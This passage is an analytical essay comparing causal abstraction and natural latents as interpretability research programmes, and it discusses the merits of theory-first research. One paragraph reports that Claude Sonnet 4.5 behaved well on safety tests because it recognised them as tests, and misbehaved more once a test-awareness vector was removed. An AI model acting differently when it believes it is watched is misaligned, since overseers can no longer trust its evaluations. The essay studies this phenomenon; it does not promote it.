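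Natural latents also have graded errors, measured in bits, and one of the two conditions, redundancy, would be easy to train on. If the latent takes a limited number of values, a researcher could test redundancy by training a second network to predict the latent from one observable. That network's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than H(Λ | X₁) except through sampling error, so a low loss shows that the redundancy error is low.

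Mediation is harder. Its error is a difference between two entropies:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = H(X₂ | Λ) − H(X₂ | X₁, Λ)

A trained predictor gives an upper limit on each entropy, but the difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the difference between the entropies. If the predictor given both X₁ and Λ is poor, the measured difference is too small, and the latent seems to mediate when it doesn't. This isn't a problem with coin flips, because their probabilities are known exactly, but with photographs or text both predictors would be imperfect by unknown amounts.

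This explains the lack of a search method fairly well, because a loss that rewards a bad predictor will mislead the search. It explains the lack of any experiment less well, because a researcher could calculate the true entropies for data from a simulated die and compare the estimates with them. De Andrade and colleagues also trained a network that separates shared from private information between vision tasks, so networks can be trained on related objectives.

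### Who proposes the concept

People wrote the four algorithms for Alpaca and thought of ordinary addition for Llama. Using DAS therefore didn't require a way to work out what to look for, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. Sparse autoencoders don't start from a hypothesis, and their features were no better than neurons at matching the variables the benchmark tests. Discovering concepts without a hypothesis therefore looks hard for any method. Natural latents are supposed to make it possible by using the structure of the data to identify the concept.

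However, a researcher can supply a candidate latent, as Wentworth and Lorell do in their own examples. For instance, a researcher could train a network on die rolls, find the directions that best predict the bias, and measure both errors. The lack of a proposed concept explains why natural latents have no search method comparable to DAS, but researchers could have run a simple check of a proposed latent for years.

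### A promise about minds nobody has seen

Researchers can test a causal abstraction claim about Alpaca by running the model. Alice's guarantee for natural latents covers every mediator that any Bob might use, so no number of experiments could establish it, and Wentworth and Lorell had to prove it. They strengthened the guarantee between the March and September versions of their 2025 paper, and the link between the two kinds of natural latent was not established until August 2026.

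The theory doesn't specify how a network would represent a natural latent, because a natural latent stays the same under any relabelling. It could be a single direction, a curve, or a code spread over several layers. This is a more serious obstacle than the time spent on proofs. Proofs did take up a lot of time, but the main theorem's proof is only a few lines long, and experiments could have gone ahead without the missing link.

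In *The Plan*, Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents tell us a lot about what information has to be passed around but much less about how to represent it. He considers it a wide-open question how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network. Critics of the wider research programme had raised the same point, in one exchange under the heading *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*.

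DAS didn't include a theory of this either. Its assumption that concepts lie along straight directions may be wrong for some concepts, but it gave gradient descent a space to search. This difference between the two theories probably best explains why only one became a search method.

The critics in that exchange also doubted that finding the real-world meaning of activations is a separate task from reverse-engineering a network. People usually understand a network's inputs, so learning how the network transforms them also helps test what its activations mean. If that is right, a group pursuing the harder goal could still have started with the easier kind of interpretability and built on it.

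### People, money and software

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people work full time on this area. It names four, including Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of condensation is a separate line of work. The estimate is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic. No similar estimate seems to exist for causal abstraction, but the benchmark paper alone has 23 authors from a dozen institutions. They may not all work on causal abstraction full time, but the number suggests a much larger community.

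That community can't be the main reason DAS exists. *Interpretability at Scale* has five authors, about as many people as the review lists for natural abstractions. The larger community came later, and the method probably attracted much of it. A library and a leaderboard give a new researcher something to improve within a few months. By comparison, the code in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper is a short script that computes one entropy for a coin.

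Money may matter for experiments on large models, but it matters much less for small ones. A network as small as the equality networks, trained on die rolls, would run on a laptop. Wentworth and Lorell also had grants, so hardware costs can't have ruled out such an experiment.

Peer review might have pushed the two groups in different directions. The benchmark appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, where reviewers tend to ask for experiments. Natural latents developed mostly in forum posts, whose readers were often more interested in the proofs. Readers did check the proofs, and Harwood and Gillen found the fatal flaw in the 2025 proof from the published post, but perhaps too few readers insisted on data.

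### What Wentworth and Lorell were trying to do

When Wentworth and Lorell posted their 2025 paper on LessWrong, a reader asked how they expected the work to lead to applications in AI safety. One of the two replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models was "probably very deeply confused" about abstraction, language and intelligence in general. The plan was to work out the core of a theory of agency first and then apply it, possibly with help from AI.

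*The Plan* describes the same priorities in more detail. Wentworth wants to test the mathematics mainly by checking whether it fits ordinary physical systems. In 2025 the main focus moved from natural latents to whatever should come next. His list of open problems includes why so many technical diagrams have the same form, where high-level laws such as the gas laws come from, and how to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary alone, but not how to build a tool for finding concepts in language models.

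The two people who know the theory best weren't trying to build a method, so its absence doesn't reflect a failed attempt. It would be unfair to count that absence as evidence that natural latents don't exist in networks.

Still, their choice can't be the whole explanation. The definition and pyvene are both public, so anyone who disagreed with them could have run the test on die rolls. But if everyday concepts need several latents in combination, as Wentworth expects, searching for "tree" in a language model would be premature, and the decision to wait follows from the theory being unfinished.

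### Did the theory come first?

Only part of DAS grew out of a theory, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. Its basic operation, copying activations from one run of a network into another, also came from elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues cite three groups that argued for it: Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020), Geiger and colleagues (2021) and Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2022). Vig's group was studying gender bias in language models and borrowed its approach from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the paths by which a cause has its effect. Researchers would almost certainly be copying activations between runs today even if nobody had defined an exact transformation.

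Sometimes the methods also came before the theory. DAS was in use for two years before the 2025 journal paper supplied a full theory of what it does. Describing older methods in the same theory helps researchers compare them, but their inventors developed them without it. As early as 2023, Wu and colleagues listed existing methods that the theory could represent, including mediation analysis.

The theory did add a correct answer for each swap. Someone who patches activations without a high-level model can see that the output changed and by how much, but not what it should have become. Measuring the change is enough to find out which parts of a network matter, and the benchmark's other track, on circuits, uses patching in roughly this way.

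A high-level causal model predicts what the output should be after an intervention, and DAS trains on these predictions. Without them, DAS would have no loss function, and a researcher couldn't use it to find out that Alpaca probably doesn't use the midpoint of the range.

Interchange interventions also came from the oldest part of the theory, the 2017 requirement of Rubenstein and colleagues that intervening and summarising give the same result in either order. Each interchange intervention checks this requirement for one pair of inputs. DAS also needed linear directions, an idea from Smolensky's generation, and gradient descent from machine learning, neither of which came from work on abstraction. Later, more elaborate definitions, including τ-abstraction and its stronger forms, seem to have contributed less to the method. They mainly clarified what a good score would have to mean.

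## What the comparison says about theory-first research

Causal abstraction led to a search method within six years, while natural latents have no comparable one. That counts against theory-first research only if producing methods early is a good measure of a theory, and researchers disagree about this. *Synthesizing standalone world models*, a research proposal on the funding website Manifund, describes two risks: research that starts too abstractly may not reach a working method in time, and research that starts too close to today's language models may not carry over to far more capable systems.

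### Judging a theory by what people can do with it

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind puts the most weight on practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, a change it announced in late 2025. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and picks a proxy task, a test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal.

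Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activations and how few active features they needed. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how much an improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but mostly they didn't.

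The team's favourite success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on some existing safety tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete.

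Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and is sceptical of "ungrounded long-term bets". It would judge even the most ambitious attempts to understand networks by their results on tasks, with no exception for theory.

DAS isn't an obvious success by this standard either. It beat its rivals on a benchmark of swaps, but performing swaps isn't itself a safety goal, and the Sonnet result needed only a simple vector. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) does credit causal abstraction with improving the steering of language models, though its author, Christopher Potts, belongs to the group that developed causal abstraction.

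Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made an earlier, milder critique in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They weren't hostile to theory, since Chan had helped introduce causal scrubbing and Jenner was looking for a theory of abstraction himself. They worried most about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had called the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and he had begun the theory to test the hypothesis. In April, September and December 2021 he seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but by March 2023 there had been no major test.

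The three critics also wanted more precision. Two of Wentworth's theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the critics wrote out full statements and proofs. Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that a small summary captures everything relevant far away, although his theorems didn't address the summary's size.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had pursued a similar theory himself, was disappointed by the mathematics. One theorem required infinitely many variables and gave no useful approximation for a finite number. Soares wanted to know what it implied about the concept of a window, and there are only finitely many windows. Another theorem showed that probabilities take a simple form if a small summary of the evidence exists. Soares thought the existence of the summary was what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was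 a big gap. On balance, Soares was still enthusiastic about the direction of the work. He objected more to claims that the theorems didn't support than to the lack of tools.

### A guarantee about systems nobody has built

Wentworth accepted much of this. He said he had been overexcited when he wrote "basically proven", and that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. But he defended his informality, arguing that formal detail is wasted until someone knows which definitions are right, and that academic incentives favour results that are easy to defend over results that teach the most. In 2022 he had run some simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, but he said that for the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

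One of the critics agreed about academic incentives. He added that people can also fail in the opposite way, by thinking about important problems for years without ever producing a result anyone can use.

The 2023 version of *The Plan* makes the fullest case against judging research by its early tools. Most technology improves because people build something, notice what goes wrong and fix it. That process can't fix a failure nobody notices, such as an AI system hiding its mistakes, and a sufficiently capable system may not leave time for a second attempt. Wentworth concludes that extra research is most valuable where trial and error fails. If so, a tool that works on today's networks may be a poor sign of progress, because trial and error might well have produced it anyway.

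He also argues that some definitions hold up under pressure and others don't. Suppose a device that processes secret signals also leaks a radio signal, and its designer ensures that the leak has zero correlation with the secret. The leak can still reveal information. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but the leak reveals 0.92 bits about the secret. If the designer had instead required zero mutual information, an eavesdropper could learn nothing about the secret from the leak by any method.

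Wentworth wants a definition of a concept that is as robust as mutual information. He objects to choosing neurons, or directions in activation space (which DAS assumes), as the natural units of a network just because they are simple to measure. He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in trained systems tend to match natural abstractions in their environment. Researchers could then build what he calls a pragmascope. They would train a network on some environment, find the structures the theorem describes, and use them to identify the natural concepts in that environment.

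The trouble with this position is that if the goal is a guarantee about future systems, a lack of tools today never counts against the theory. Some people also doubt that such a guarantee is achievable. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Others think full understanding is still worth pursuing, but through experiments. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully describe what a network does.

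The position is easier to defend as advice for a few people than as advice for a whole field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability and 1 to 10 on natural abstractions. At these numbers, work on theory takes few people away from the search for practical tools.

### When a practical success should carry over

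Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a middle view in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. (Aaron Mueller also led the benchmark on which DAS did best.) They accept that practical results matter and ask which claims each result supports.

Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher might find that certain activations predict refusal. A stronger finding is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. An even stronger claim is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that got past its defences. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the stronger ones.

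Activation patching can show that changing one part of a network is enough to change the output, but not that the network needs that part or that changing another part wouldn't have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half used wording that could suggest more than the method had established, such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure is rough because it depends on how they interpreted common verbs. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

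They can also answer the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. Suppose that the sentiment in a training set changes whenever the topic does. A method trained on it may find a direction that looks like sentiment but is partly topic, and it will then fail on text where the two vary separately. A researcher who knows what condition the data must meet to distinguish them can check it in advance. Joshi and colleagues likewise attribute the disappointing results of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to training data that didn't determine which features should carry over.

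This makes theory useful even to someone who cares only about results. Its role here is more modest than the one Wentworth has in mind, because it concerns particular methods and datasets, and because experiments can test the conditions. But safety work often needs the strongest kind of claim, about what would have happened in a single case, and Joshi and colleagues admit that such claims are exceptionally difficult to establish.

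### Looking for signs of progress before there is a method

It should be possible to judge an unfinished theory without waiting for it to produce tools or taking its promise on trust. Nobody in this dispute has given a full list of criteria, but most of them use some. Chan, Lang and Jenner value precise claims because a single counterexample can refute them. DeepMind's team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. Wentworth checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems.

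The comparison suggests asking whether a theory's theorems hold up when checked, whether its authors find and admit their errors, whether it works on examples it wasn't built from, and whether its supporters name tests in advance.

### Theorems that survive checking

Natural latents do better here than Wentworth's earlier work. The error bounds hold for a finite number of variables, which fills a gap Soares had found. The main theorem has two different short proofs, and a computer has checked the link between the two versions of the definition. The record before that is poor. Besides the flawed 2025 proof, an earlier theorem about redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch, as Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner. He also gave 80% odds that another statement, for which he had once mentioned a proof, was false.

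The main theorems behind causal abstraction seem to have held up, but a correct theorem can also show that a definition allows too much. Sutter and colleagues proved such a theorem about causal abstraction when they showed that unrestricted alignment maps make the test trivial.

Natural latents have a similar problem. The translation theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that some functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's variable is a message scrambled by such a function, it contains all the information in the original, yet nobody could recover the message from it. Alice and Bob would then share a concept in the theorem's sense without being able to translate it. Wentworth agreed, and said that how minds represent information had become his main topic of work. Surviving theorems are therefore good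 evidence that the mathematics is sound, but much weaker evidence that the definition is right.

### Errors found and admitted

Wentworth concedes mistakes readily and in public. He did so with Soares, the three critics, and the reader who asked about his fluid example, and again when Harwood and Gillen refuted the resampling step. However, he and Lorell had earlier dismissed their own counterexamples to that step.

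He has also been more optimistic than the results supported. By March 2023 he had described the core theory of natural abstractions as 80% "nailed down". The 2025 version of *The Plan* suggests that natural latents may be the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and most of the work on them came after the 80% estimate.

Causal abstraction researchers have found some of their own errors. Beckers and Halpern showed that exact transformation allowed absurd matches, and Geiger and colleagues ran the extra search that made BERT's perfect score look less impressive. The argument about silent pathways is less encouraging, because the two sides ended up disagreeing about whether there was an error.

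### Examples the theory wasn't built on

The evidence for causal abstraction is strongest here. It wasn't first defined for neural networks, but it now helps explain how Llama adds months, and that explanation differs from the one earlier work suggested. However, a short algorithm can solve most of the tasks, such as comparing prices or completing a sentence with the right name, and nobody can write a comparable algorithm for "friend".

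Natural latents look weakest in their applications. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor that would use natural latents found inside an image-generating network to let a user make changes such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest and hackiest approach at every step. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth now considers the project a pretty major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

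Wentworth and Lorell made one serious attempt at a practical tool, so the decision to work on theory first does not fully explain the missing method. The failure is weak evidence against the theory, because the attempt was hasty and the hacks may have failed for unrelated reasons. It is still some evidence, because they had hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better than the features in existing editors.

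A reader of the 2025 version of *The Plan* saw a deeper problem. He compared Wentworth's approach to a mistake Francis Bacon warned about in the seventeenth century, jumping from a few examples straight to the most general principles. Rigid objects and categories such as "tree" seemed importantly different to him, and he doubted that one definition should cover both. His criticism may be too harsh, because the gas and the die also differ from each other. But physicists and statisticians already understood the probabilities of both systems.

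### Tests named in advance

DAS does well here because the high-level model determines the correct answer to every swap in advance, and some hypotheses have failed. It is weaker when the alignment maps are flexible or when researchers choose settings after seeing the scores.

There are some good proposed tests of natural latents, such as the die-roll experiment and checking the prediction that a shared concept loses its features one at a time. Either could give a result that contradicts the theory, but nobody seems to have tried them on a trained network.

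Wentworth also wrote in 2022 that theory had moved faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, and that this pattern could be a warning sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. When a reader reminded him of this two years later, he replied that getting from theory to practice had been about as difficult as he expected. By then he also thought the theoretical results were far beyond what he would have predicted in 2020, which fits the first half of the pattern. Whether practice was slower than expected depends on his own judgement of what he had expected.

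### Two cases with many differences

Natural latents pass most of these checks as mathematics, but researchers have hardly applied the checks to them as an account of what networks learn. Two cases can't support much of a conclusion about whether theory-first research works.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how limited the evidence from this comparison is. Suppose first that the order of research makes no difference, and each line had a 50% chance of producing a method by now. The chance that causal abstraction would succeed and natural latents would not is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Now suppose that early experiments matter a great deal, and that causal abstraction had an 80% chance and natural latents a 20% chance. The chance of the same outcome is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views should end up about 72% confident in the second, which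 is a real but not decisive change.

The calculation also leaves out other differences between the two lines of research. Natural latents address a harder question, about every mind instead of one network whose internals can be inspected. That difficulty could explain the delay just as well, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Causal abstraction also relied on theory.

An early method can also rest on an unsettled definition, as DAS does with its restriction to rotations. But having a method helped expose this problem, because Sutter and colleagues could modify and run it. Natural latents may have equally serious problems that no one has had the means to discover.

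### What cheaper proofs change

In an early essay, Wentworth wrote that he would ignore certain mathematical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that none had. In 2026, language models did much of this kind of work for natural latents, in the machine-checked theorem and the improvements that followed within weeks.

This weakens one of Wentworth's replies to his critics. He had argued against adding formal detail before the right definitions are known, which is sensible when each attempt takes months. If a researcher can state a definition and have its consequences proved or refuted in days, formalizing too early wastes much less time. Researchers should also find flawed steps like the one from 2025 sooner.

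Easy proofs can even help researchers choose a definition, because they show what it permits. A proof that every network satisfies a definition, or a counterexample to a theorem that should hold under it, is a reason to change the definition. But several definitions may pass these tests, and then proofs aren't enough to choose between them.

Chan, Lang and Jenner give an example with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of a fixed point. If the observables are the two positions, you can tell the side from either one, so the side is redundant information. But someone could also describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these may have no information in common. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which favours variables that each describe one small region of space. One of the critics answered that physicists use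 centres of mass all the time. Checking every calculation in this exchange with a theorem prover would not settle which description a mind would use.

The 2025 version of *The Plan* predicts that human understanding will continue to limit how much AI can help, partly because someone has to distinguish real progress from plausible rubbish. Lean can now do this for proofs but not for definitions, because it also accepts correct theorems about useless definitions. As proofs become easier to produce, another theorem about natural latents will be weaker evidence for the theory than it would have been in 2023, and the die-roll experiment will matter more by comparison.
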